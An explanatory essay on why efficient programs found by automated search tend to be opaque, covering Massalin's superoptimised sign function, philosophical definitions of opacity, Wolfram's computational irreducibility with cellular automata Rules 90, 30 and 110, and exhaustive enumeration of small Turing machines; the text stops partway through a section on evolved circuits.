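# Why efficient programs found by automated search tend to be opaque, and what computational irreducibility has to do with it

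## Programs found by search, and what it means to understand one

In program search, a person decides what a program should do and how to score attempts. A computer then generates and tests candidates, sometimes billions of them, and keeps those with the best scores. The resulting program can be shorter or faster than any a person has written for the task, and often nobody can say why it works.

People offer two explanations for why efficient programs found by search tend to be opaque. The more modest one is that the features that make a program readable add instructions or running time, so a search for efficient programs tends to lose them. The stronger one, from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, appeals to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can in general find its outcome with much less work than running it. Wolfram argues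 that if powerful programs are irreducible, people should not expect to find an account of how they work that is short enough for a person to understand.

### Writing a program and searching for one

A human author starts from a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and builds from parts with foreseeable behaviour: a comparison, a loop, a sorting routine from a library. The author has a reason for each part before putting it in, and those reasons, collected, are most of an explanation. (Authors forget, and colleagues leave, so plenty of human code is baffling too.)

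A search skips that stage. It needs a supply of candidates and a score to improve, such as tests passed, running time or length. Any candidate that scores well survives, whatever its internal arrangement. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram compares the result to a wall fitted together from stones lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available.

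A search can generate candidate programs in several ways. Enumeration tries every possible program in order of size, so it cannot miss the shortest one that passes. Random mutation alters one small piece of a program at a time and keeps the change unless the score drops. Wolfram found that even this crude method usually reached a satisfactory solution in small models of machine learning. Evolution does the same with a population of programs and may also combine parts of different programs. Reinforcement learning trains a system to build a program step by step, making the steps that led to high scores more likely. Gradient descent works on programs with many adjustable numbers, such as neural networks, and changes each number slightly in the direction that improves the score. A language model can also propose code, which an automatic evaluator scores, and the best attempts go back to the model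 as material for the next round.

Enumeration gives the firmest results of any search method, but it becomes impractical soonest because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their size. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram enumerated Turing machines, idealised computers whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. With two symbols and one internal state, there are 16 possible machines. Two states give 4,096, three give 2,985,984, and four give 4,294,967,296.

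### Efficient in which resource?

Whether a program is efficient depends on the resource being measured, which may be program size, running time, memory, or the number of components in a circuit. A program that uses little of one resource can use a lot of another.

In Wolfram's enumeration, 299 two-state machines compute the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They are all the same size, but some finish in one step, while others have a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the length of the input. Another function has only one three-state machine that computes it, apart from a trivial mirror copy, and that machine also takes exponential time. A four-state machine computes the same function with a worst-case time that settles at 7 steps.

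A lookup table, which stores every answer in advance, is the extreme case of this trade-off between speed and size. It runs about as fast as any program could, but its size grows in proportion to the number of answers. A search for speed alone, with no limit on size, might well return such a table, which nobody would find hard to understand. Anyone who claims that efficiency makes programs opaque therefore has to specify which resource the programs use efficiently.

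### The sign function in four instructions

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) introduced the superoptimiser, a program that searches for the shortest instruction sequence equivalent to a given one. Its opening example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. Massalin's program tried all sequences of length one, then length two, and so on. Granlund and Kenner, in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, point out that it used only a subset of the machine's instructions, so "shortest" means shortest within that subset.

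For the Motorola 68020 processor, a standard compiler turned the sign function into nine instructions. Massalin reckoned that most programmers working by hand would need eight and clever ones six, using comparisons and conditional jumps. The search returned four instructions, with neither:

```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 becomes d0 + d0
subx.l  d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        d0 becomes 0 - d0 - carry
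addx.l  d1,d1     d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1. Both are registers, 32-bit storage slots inside the processor. A register stores a negative number −n as 2³² − n, so the leftmost bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others.

The carry flag is one extra bit beside the registers. After an addition, it holds whatever digit spilled over the left-hand end. After a subtraction, it is 1 if the calculation had to borrow because it took a larger bit pattern from a smaller one. (A feasibility study by the software firm Embecosm notes that the processor keeps a copy of the carry, called "x", for chained arithmetic; Massalin writes "carry".) All four instructions set this bit and the last three also read it, so each instruction can affect the next in a way the register names don't show.

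Here are the traces, the step-by-step records, for four inputs:

| Input | After `add`: d0, carry | After `subx`: d1, carry | After `negx`: d0, carry | After `addx`: d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | −10, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −6, 1 | −1, 1 | 5, 1 | −1 |
| −2,147,483,648 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1 |

All four answers are right, but the table gives no reason to expect the right answer for a fifth input. Someone could add rows for a long time without finding such a reason.

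The missing reason is short. Let *s* be 1 if the input is negative and 0 otherwise, and let *z* be 0 if the input is zero and 1 otherwise.

Doubling a number shifts its bits one place to the left and pushes the leftmost bit into the carry, so the carry now equals *s*. The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, leaving −*s*. That subtraction borrows exactly when *s* is 1, so the carry remains *s*.

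The third instruction takes the doubled input and the carry away from zero. Taking anything at all from zero forces a borrow. A positive input has a nonzero double, a negative input brings a carry of 1, and zero brings neither, so the carry now equals *z*. The last instruction adds −*s*, −*s* and *z*:

output = *z* − 2*s*

That is 1 − 0 for a positive input, 0 − 0 for zero, and 1 − 2 for a negative input, so one line accounts for all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs.

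Massalin's own account is nearly the same, but one claim in it is ambiguous. Massalin writes that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero. This is true if "d0" means the original input. Many readers would take it to mean the register's value when the third instruction begins, and then the claim fails for the most negative integer. Its double is 2³², one bit too long for the register, so d0 holds 0 at that point. The answer is still correct only because the previous step left a carry, which makes the third instruction set the carry too.

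Massalin's tests would not have caught a mistake at the most negative integer. They tried −1000, 0 and 456, then every integer from −1024 to 1024. Replacing `negx` with the plain `neg` instruction, which ignores the incoming carry, gives a program that passes all of these tests. That program returns −2 for the most negative integer, which is the only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs it gets wrong.

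The 68000 family needs at least four instructions, according to Massalin, but three are enough on Intel's 8086. The first fills a second register with copies of the sign bit, which gives −*s* directly. The second negates the input, which sets the carry to *z*, and the third adds −*s*, −*s* and *z* as before. The same explanation therefore applies even though the instructions differ. The awkward case disappears because no instruction doubles the input. O’Reilly's *2-7. Sign Function*, an extract from the programming manual *Hacker's Delight*, also gives four instructions for most machines and three for those with suitable comparison instructions.

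The result is optimal only in size. Massalin claims no more than "a very good job" for speed, and the absolute-value function shows why the shortest program may not be the fastest. With jumps ruled out, the search needed five instructions, while the textbook method takes three. The longer program may still be faster on processors where jumps are slow.

### Tracing, predicting, explaining, verifying

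People use "understand" for several abilities, and the sign function is an example where they differ. One is tracing, which means following the program on one input, as each row of the table does. A patient reader can do this by looking up each instruction in the processor manual.

Predicting means knowing the output without running the program, and a person can do it well without understanding the mechanism. Someone who has watched the program handle a thousand inputs may guess that it computes the sign and predict the next thousand outputs correctly without knowing what the carry does.

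An explanation is an account, shorter than the traces, of why the program gives the right output on a whole class of inputs. It also lets us answer questions about programs that nobody has run. For example, we can use the formula *z* − 2*s* and the steps behind it to work out what replacing `negx` with `neg` would do, and on which input. In *Opacity thought through*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2021) makes this point with a thought experiment about a super-scientist named Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see how one step depends on another, and may be unable to work out what would have followed if one step had been different. In Beisbart's view, she therefore lacks understanding.

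Verifying is establishing that the program meets its specification, and it can go ahead without an explanation. A current computer can run all 4.3 billion inputs of the sign function in seconds and settle the matter while nobody learns anything about carries. (For a 64-bit version, at a billion inputs a second, the same check would take about 585 years, so this is no general remedy.)

A high test score is weaker evidence that a program is correct than a full logical analysis. Massalin's first superoptimiser used such an analysis to compare programs, but it managed only about 40 candidates a second and got no further than three instructions in reasonable time. Replacing the analysis with a handful of tests raised the rate to 50,000 a second. Massalin then inspected the programs that passed by hand and reported never having found a wrong one. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, likewise says that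 sequences that pass the tests are usually correct, though not guaranteed to be, and that a person can check them. Checking by hand depends on the programs being only about a dozen instructions long.

### Opaque to whom?

Definitions of opacity usually start from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind large simulations, which perform far more steps than anyone could examine and justify.

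By that measure, the four-instruction program hardly seems opaque, since every step is visible. Yet a competent programmer can read every step and still be baffled. Beisbart objects to the definition on similar grounds, partly because it leaves unclear which elements are relevant, and partly because it covers knowledge but not understanding. He instead calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

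The most useful definition of opacity for found programs combines ideas from Humphreys and Beisbart. A program is opaque to a group of readers if they can read its traces but have no explanation of it. Opacity is then relative to a reader and a time, as in Humphreys, and concerns the question of *why*, as in Beisbart.

Massalin's results show that a program's opacity depends on what the reader knows. One pair of instructions, which doubles a register and then subtracts with carry, turns a sign into 0 or −1. It appeared in the programs for both the sign function and absolute value. Massalin planned to compile a list of such idioms. A reader with that list would recognize half of the sign program at a glance, and so would find the same program less opaque.

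Philosophers disagree about where opacity comes from. Julian Newman, in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, argues that simulations are opaque when their developers neglect good software engineering, and that human limits have little to do with it. Ramón Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not come from any limitation of the observer. Newman's remedy assumes a developer who could have structured the code better, but an automated search has no such developer unless someone makes its score reward structure. Alvarado's kind of opacity is closer to what Wolfram's argument requires, because more skill or effort from the reader would not remove it.

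### The argument in four premises

Massalin called the logic of the sign program "really convoluted" and recommended using the superoptimiser only on small sections of code, so that the whole program kept the logical flow that makes it maintainable. This is an early, practical form of the first premise below. The other three come from Wolfram's 2024 essay. Wolfram accepts that one can trace all the steps of a machine-learning system, but denies that this will add up to a "global human-level explanation". His evidence is a set of small models whose inner workings look very complicated. He says one can expect them to be irreducible, but does not prove it. He also makes an exception for pockets of reducibility, which are features of an irreducible process that a shortcut can predict.

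Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Efficiency removes readable structure. The parts and divisions that help a reader cost size, time or some other resource, and optimising for that resource strips them out.
2. Search does not favour readable programs. It keeps whatever scores well, and readability is not part of the score.
3. Powerful programs are computationally irreducible. A program that makes full use of computation has no general shortcut to its results.
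4. Nobody can explain an irreducible program. Where there is no shortcut to what a program does, there is no account of why it works that is shorter than its traces.

The first two premises make opacity likely in programs found by searching for efficiency, but not unavoidable, because the sign program fits both and can be explained in one line. The claim that opacity is unavoidable depends on the third and fourth premises, which don't involve search and would apply equally to a powerful program written by hand.

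## Computational irreducibility: what it says and what has been proved

The third premise, that powerful programs are computationally irreducible, depends on an idea that Wolfram developed in the 1980s from experiments with cellular automata. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that updates all the cells at once. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Two of these rules, Rule 90 and Rule 30, look nearly the same when written out. Rule 90 has a shortcut for computing any cell in any row, but nobody has found one for Rule 30.

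### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Three neighbouring cells can hold eight combinations of 0 and 1, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, each 0 or 1, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by listing the combinations from 111 down to 000 and reading the eight outputs as a binary number (Zwirn, *Explaining Emergence*, 2023).

| Old values (left, cell, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
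|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rules differ in only two entries. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours was 1. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour were both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first five rows are:

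```
row      Rule 90                Rule 30
 0          1                      1
 1        1 0 1                  1 1 1
 2      1 0 0 0 1              1 1 0 0 1
 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1          1 1 0 1 1 1 1
 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1      1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Under Rule 90, each cell is the sum of the two cells diagonally above it, reduced to 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The 1 at the top therefore contributes to a lower cell once for every path that reaches it by moving down one row and one place left or right at each step. The cell is 1 if the number of paths is odd.

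A path that ends *x* places to the right of the centre in row *t* goes right *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2 times. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*), the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *t* steps go right. So the cell's value is C(*t*, *k*) modulo 2, or 0 if *t* + *x* is odd. In row 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and only the two at the ends are odd.

Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of *k* also appears in that of *t*, so there is no need to compute the coefficient itself. For example, the cell 200 places to the right in row 1,000 has *k* = 600, which is 512 + 64 + 16 + 8. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, which does not include 16, the cell is 0. The cell 168 places to the right has *k* = 584, or 512 + 64 + 8, so it is 1. Filling in every row down to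 row 1,000 would take about a million cell updates. The shortcut compares two ten-digit binary numbers, and doubling the row number adds just one digit.

The same method works for any starting row, because under Rule 90 the patterns that grow from separate 1s add up modulo 2. Rule 30 lacks this property because its formula contains a product. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the left, middle and right cells, the new value is *a* + *b* + *c* + *bc* modulo 2. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) uses this formula to study the rule. Two adjacent 1s produce 1101 in the next row, whereas adding their separate patterns would give 1001.

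Even simple questions about Rule 30 remain open. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers about its centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. One problem is whether the column ever starts repeating. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that it never settles to all 0s or all 1s, but does not rule out any longer period. Nobody knows whether the column is random either. If the starting row is random, each cell is provably equally likely to be 0 or 1, but that proof does not apply when the row starts with a single 1, as it does here.

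### Why an exact definition is hard

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram treats each step of a system as requiring a certain amount of computational effort. He writes that traditional science relies on much of that effort being unnecessary. For example, an astronomer can use a formula to calculate an idealised planet's position on any future date without calculating its positions in between. If a system is irreducible, tracing each step is effectively the only way to find the outcome.

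Taken literally, that is too strict. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 but stores every row with its 0s and 1s swapped, then swaps them back at the end. It never stores the automaton's intermediate rows, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, raise the general problem that a definition has to specify how much a computation may differ from the original and still count as following it.

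Defining irreducibility as the absence of any faster program raises another difficulty. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a Turing machine takes *f*(*n*) steps, another can do the same computation in ε*f*(*n*) + *n* steps, where ε is as small as one likes. The second machine uses a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for a whole block of cells.

In rule 30, for example, the values of ten adjacent cells ten rows later depend on 30 cells in the present row, so a table with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, covers every case. A computer that could look up an entry in this table in one operation would compute ten cells ten rows ahead at a time and need only a hundredth as many operations, but the number of operations would still grow as the square of the row number. A workable definition of irreducibility therefore has to ignore constant factors and consider only how the number of operations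 grows. Wolfram acknowledges the difficulty of what he calls "bigger primitives" in his 2026 essay on small Turing machines.

Irreducibility can only be a property of infinitely many cases that one fixed program has to handle. For any single input, the fastest program just prints the answer, and for a finite list of inputs, a program can look up the answers in a stored table.

An apparent formula can also contain a table. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes Rule 30 along its diagonals. Given a diagonal's description, the time needed to find a cell on it grows only with the number of digits in the row number. But each cell of the centre column lies on a different diagonal, and the descriptions grow quickly, from 105 terms at index 20 to 64,939 at index 44. The paper treats the computation needed to produce these descriptions as a separate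 problem and claims no lower bound on the computation needed to find a centre cell.

Finally, the amount of work depends on the machine. Checking whether a string of *n* characters is a palindrome takes about *n*² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and about *n* on one with two. Extra tapes can never reduce the number of steps below roughly its square root. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) explains that simulating *t* steps of a one-dimensional cellular automaton takes on the order of *t*² operations on a serial computer, but only on the order of *t* steps on a parallel one.

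### The definition by Zwirn and Delahaye

Zwirn and Delahaye reject several definitions before giving their own. One would require the Kolmogorov complexity of each row (the length of the shortest program that prints it) to keep up with the Kolmogorov complexity of the row number. But an automaton that merely adds a 1 at each end of a solid block passes that test. Another would require each row to take a long time to produce from its shortest description. This fails for functions whose only values are 0 and 1, since neither value takes long to print. They conclude that irreducibility depends on how successive states are related, which no single state shows.

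Their definition applies to any function *f* from whole numbers to whole numbers, such as the successive states of an automaton written as numbers. It has three parts:

1. An *enumerator* of *f* (they call it an E-Turing machine) computes *f*(*n*) for every *n*, and on the way its tape holds *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the most efficient enumerator takes.
2. A machine *approximates* an enumerator if its tape holds data *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on in order, and one fixed machine P can turn each *rᵢ* into *f*(*i*) at negligible cost. "Negligible" means that the cost of converting *rₙ*, divided by *T*(*n*)/*n*, tends to zero as *n* grows.
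3. The function *f* is *computationally irreducible* if every Turing machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* approximates an enumerator.

The quantity *T*(*n*)/*n* is the average time per state, so P may take only a small fraction of that time. Zwirn and Delahaye use this limit to prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than the best enumerator by more than a constant factor. Any machine that computes the function can be modified to pause at each *rᵢ*, run P and write down *f*(*i*). The modified machine is an enumerator, so it needs at least *T*(*n*) steps. The pauses together take negligible time compared with *T*(*n*), so the original machine must also need at least about *T*(*n*) steps.

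The word "negligible" may make the definition too narrow for whole rows of an automaton. Running Rule 30 to row *n* takes about *n*² steps, or about *n* per row. Swapping the 0s and 1s of a row back also takes about *n* steps, so a program that stores swapped rows does not seem to count as an approximation, and Rule 30 would not be irreducible. Zwirn later restated the condition to allow each conversion to take a number of steps proportional to *T*(*n*)/*n*. The swapping program then counts as an approximation, but the proof no longer works as it stands, because the conversions could together take as many steps as the whole computation.

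Neither version has a proven example. In 2023 Zwirn described it as an open problem whether any computationally irreducible function exists. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, the *n*th prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The last can be ruled out because repeated squaring skips most of the smaller powers, reaching 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in nine squarings and five doublings. Listing every power of two up to 2ⁿ takes about *n*² operations on digits, while repeated squaring with fast multiplication takes a number that grows only slightly faster than *n*.

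### Proofs about time and about Rule 110

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a form of the time hierarchy theorem for two-tape Turing machines. If the time limit rises by a factor that grows faster than log *n*, these machines can solve problems that none of them could solve within the old limit. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*².

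The proof uses diagonalisation. It constructs a program D that takes another program as input, runs that program on its own text for a limited number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the limit gives a different answer from D when the input is its own text, so no program that fast computes what D computes. The logarithm accounts for the overhead of running one program inside another.

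Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² *n*. So no general method can get the results of arbitrary programs much sooner than by running them. This is the nearest thing to a proof of irreducibility, but it rules out only a general shortcut, and a particular program may still have one.

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that diagonalisation easily proves every Turing-complete computation irreducible. It uses a different definition from Zwirn, who in the same year called the existence of even one example an open problem. In the functorial account, a process is irreducible when combining its successive stages saves no computation over doing them separately. A diagonal argument can show that a proposed shortcut fails for some input,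 but this does not imply that it fails for the particular input someone cares about.

The strongest results for a specific cellular automaton concern Rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can perform any computation given a suitable starting row. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

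The proof uses cyclic tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first symbol of a string and, if it was a 1, add the next word from a fixed list to the end. It shows that a cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine and that Rule 110 can simulate the tag system. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) re-examined the argument and supplied details, such as how to decode the result.

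Some runs of Rule 110 are easy to predict even though the rule is universal. A row of 0s stays a row of 0s, and a universal system can also run programs whose results can be found without running every step. Cook's universality proof requires a carefully prepared starting row. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how this row encodes the Turing machine and its tape in a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side.

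Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in a time no greater than some power of the input's length. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P to speed up with parallel processors, because a drastic speed-up for it would give one for every problem in P. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), the result holds when the input gives *t* in unary, as a string of *t* marks. If *t* were written in ordinary digits, it would be so short that running the rule for *t* steps would take exponential time relative to the input's length.

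To get this result, Neary and Woods had to find a much faster way for Rule 110 to simulate a Turing machine. People had assumed that the simulation needed exponentially more steps than the Turing machine itself, and with that slowdown the difficulty of ordinary problems would not carry over to Rule 110. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives the improved time for simulating *t* steps as about *t*³ log *t*.

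P-completeness does not prove irreducibility. It rules out a drastic parallel shortcut only if P contains inherently sequential problems, and *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) notes that this is widely believed but not proved. It also does not rule out a serial program that predicts Rule 110 in, say, *t*^1.5 steps instead of *t*².

Neary and Woods's result and the time hierarchy theorem together prove, without any unproved assumption, that Rule 110 has no shortcut as good as Rule 90's for starting rows in general. Suppose it had one that worked for every starting row of Cook's type, with a running time that grew only with the number of digits in *t*. Then anyone could encode a Turing machine in such a row and read off the result of a 2ⁿ-step computation in a time no greater than some power of *n*, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Rule 110 may still have such a shortcut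 for a starting row with a single 1. There is no comparable proof for Rule 30.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence and its critics

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple amount to "computations of equivalent sophistication". Predicting such a process also takes computation, whether by a brain or a machine. Wolfram reasons that a predictor no more sophisticated than the process cannot be expected to reach the result in fewer steps.

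The principle is a hypothesis. It does not formally define "sophistication", and the evidence for it consists largely of systems that look complicated and that nobody has managed to shortcut. However, Wolfram found one class of systems whose behaviour does not appear simple but is reducible. He "strongly suspects" that such cases are very rare.

Even if the principle is true, it does not by itself imply irreducibility, because it equates what systems can compute, not how fast they compute it. Two universal systems can compute the same things even if one takes exponentially longer, in which case the faster one can predict the slower.

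In *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the cognitive scientist Harry Foundalis makes a different objection to the principle. Wolfram writes that even a very simple starting row may generate blocks corresponding to essentially all possible starting rows, so that every computation would appear somewhere in the pattern. Foundalis argues that for Rule 110 the chance of this is "practically zero", because a useful computation needs a long and exact arrangement of cells. Without Wolfram's claim, he says, the principle reduces to the familiar fact that some cellular automata are universal when someone prepares the starting row.

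Foundalis gives a probabilistic argument on a personal website. It contains at least one plain mistake, the claim that finite automata can compute every function whose computation always ends, when they cannot even recognise palindromes. His main complaint does not depend on that claim. Cook's theorem covers only prepared starting rows, and nobody has extended it to simple ones. But a pattern that never contains a universal computation might still be irreducible, so the objection weakens Wolfram's reason for expecting irreducibility without providing a shortcut for predicting the pattern.

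The philosophy paper *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that is hard to foresee from the parts. Irreducibility limits only how far the number of steps can be cut, so a fast computer can still predict a slow process by simulating every step before the process finishes.

### Testing every small Turing machine

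Wolfram's essay of January 2026 offers evidence that does not depend on how complicated a pattern looks. Computer scientists have proved very few lower bounds on how long a task takes, because a proof has to cover programs that nobody has thought of. Wolfram suggested in 2002 that one can get around this, if the programs are small enough, by running them all and seeing which is fastest.

Each Turing machine in the enumeration starts at the right-hand end of a whole number written in binary. It stops when its head first moves to the right of its starting position, and the digits then on the tape are the output. A machine that stops for every input computes a *total function*. Wolfram calls a machine an isolate if no other machine of its size, apart from trivial mirror copies, computes the same function.

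| | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Possible machines | 4,096 | 2,985,984 |
| Machines that always stop | 2,017 | about 1,455,560 |
| Total functions | 189 | about 18,000 |
| Isolates | 105 | about 13,000 |

The three-state figures are estimates, because no general method exists for determining whether a machine will stop. Wolfram tested inputs up to 2 million and runs of up to 100 million steps. Some failures to stop appear only at larger inputs. For example, one machine stops for every input up to 150 but runs forever on 151.

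If only one three-state machine computes a function, the running time of that isolate is a lower bound for computing the function with three states. No function computed by the two-state machines needed more than quadratic time. Several of these machines take exponential time, but they compute trivial functions that other two-state machines compute quickly. With three states, some functions take at least exponential time to compute.

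The slowest of these isolates is machine 600720. Given the input 34, it runs for 315,391 steps and leaves the number 2¹¹⁴⁸ − 1 on the tape, which is 1,148 binary digits long. Any machine that produces this output has to travel out over those digits and back, but that accounts for only 2,295 of the steps.

Wolfram first noticed this machine in the 1990s and, with considerable effort, analysed part of its behaviour. He has found formulas for the output on certain kinds of input, which are therefore pockets of reducibility, but no simple formula for the vast majority of inputs. He expects the machine to be irreducible in general but has not proved it.

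An exhaustive search of the 4.3 billion four-state machines found 1,602 that compute the same function as 600720. Some take exactly as long as 600720 on every input. The rest take as long on about half the inputs, and on the others the difference in running time grows only linearly with the input's length. Since the running time grows exponentially, Wolfram can say that no four-state machine is asymptotically faster. The search did not cover machines with five or more states.

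Machine 1342057 is the isolate whose worst-case time is exponential but can be cut to 7 steps by adding a fourth state. It computes a simple function, in which the difference between output and input repeats with period 16 as the input increases. Of the 2,220 four-state machines that compute this function, 1,583 have the same worst-case time as the original, while others take quadratic or linear time.

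Seven steps are just enough for the head to visit the last four binary digits and return. Four digits have 16 possible values, which matches the period. Three states were evidently too few to use this pattern, so the only three-state machine that gets the answers right takes exponentially many steps.

Irreducibility established in this way is therefore relative to the size of the machine. Being an isolate is also weak evidence that a machine computes a complicated function. There are so few one-state machines that hardly any duplicate each other. The eight that always stop all compute different functions, so all eight are isolates, yet Wolfram gives a formula for each.

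The size of the alphabet also matters. Machines with two states and three symbols compute about 173,000 total functions, nearly ten times as many as machines with three states and two symbols, although there are 2,985,984 machines of each kind.

Wolfram expects that, as machines get larger, more and more functions will have no significant speed-up at any size, and he would call those functions "absolutely" irreducible. Machine 600720 fits that expectation, but 1342057 does not. Comparing only three-state and four-state machines gives a limited basis for extrapolation.

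It is also doubtful that such small machines are representative of large ones. In this setup, no machine with up to four states can double or square a number, so the enumeration leaves out some of the most basic tasks people give computers. A larger machine has room for tables and intermediate results, which are the usual ways to speed up a slow computation. Wolfram replies that, by the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the richness of small machines should already be typical of much larger ones. But this argument is circular if the enumeration is meant to be evidence for the principle.

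## How optimising for efficiency removes the structure readers rely on

People read programs by looking for repeated patterns, parts that each do one job, and signs of the author's plan. Keeping these can use extra resources, so a search for efficiency may remove them. This explanation doesn't require any theory of irreducibility. How much a search removes depends on which resource it is trying to save, and in some experiments the most efficient designs were also the tidiest.

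### Repetition takes up space

Readable code repeats information. A variable name such as `total` helps the reader anticipate what the next line computes, and when ten similar cases share a layout, a reader who understands one understands the rest. But a program that contains the same long passage twice usually has a shorter equivalent that stores the passage once, so an optimiser that saves space will tend to remove the second copy.

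At the limit, a shortest program contains no pattern that anyone could use to shorten it by much. The proof takes a few lines. Fix a general-purpose programming language and let *p* be a shortest program for some task. Suppose that another program, *q*, prints the text of *p*. Then there is a second way to do the task, which is to run *q* and then run whatever it printed. The instructions for "run this, then run the result" have some fixed length *c*, whatever the task. The combined program therefore has length |*q*| + *c*, where |*q*| is the length of *q*. Since *p* is a shortest program for the task,

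|*q*| + *c* ≥ |*p*|, and so |*q*| ≥ |*p*| − *c*.

If *p* is a shortest program for its output, no program that prints *p* can be more than *c* bits shorter than *p*, where *c* is a constant. The Kolmogorov complexity of *p* is therefore almost equal to its length.

The constant might be a few hundred bits, while Massalin's four instructions for the sign function occupy only 64, so the theorem places no useful limit on programs that small.

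The proof also needs a language in which one program can run the output of another. Circuits can't do this, and a smallest circuit can be perfectly regular. For example, a chain of *n* − 1 XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, computes whether an odd number of its *n* inputs are 1. No circuit of two-input gates can do this with fewer, because each gate turns at most two lines into one and all *n* inputs have to reach a single output.

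The theorem also doesn't cover programs that save time instead of space. Compilers often "unroll" a loop, writing out its body several times so that the processor makes fewer jumps. The faster version can be longer and more repetitive than the original.

The bigger problem with using incompressibility to explain opacity is that an incompressible text can still be clear. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. No part of it can be removed, and a schoolchild can follow the proof. The shortest statements of many physical laws are also the ones people find easiest to work with.

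Nearly all strings are almost incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Incompressibility is therefore unlikely to explain why only some programs are baffling.

An explanation also differs from a compressed copy of the program. It can be much longer than the program, as the account of the sign function is, and it can draw on outside knowledge, as the shortcut for Rule 90 drew on Lucas's theorem. The proof limits how far anyone can shorten a program's text, but it does not settle how well anyone can explain the program.

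Still, without repetition, understanding one part of a program no longer helps a reader understand the next, and a contradiction elsewhere is less likely to expose a misreading. Most programs found by search probably keep some redundancy, because no general method can find the shortest programs.

### One part, several jobs

A program can also save resources by using one part for several purposes. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) give a small example in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One task was to compute whether *x* equals *y* and *w* equals *z*.

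Five NAND gates can test whether two inputs are equal, and two more can combine the results of two such tests. The obvious design therefore has two blocks of five gates and one block of two, for a total of 12. The evolved circuits used 11 gates, the minimum for this task, and had no separate blocks.

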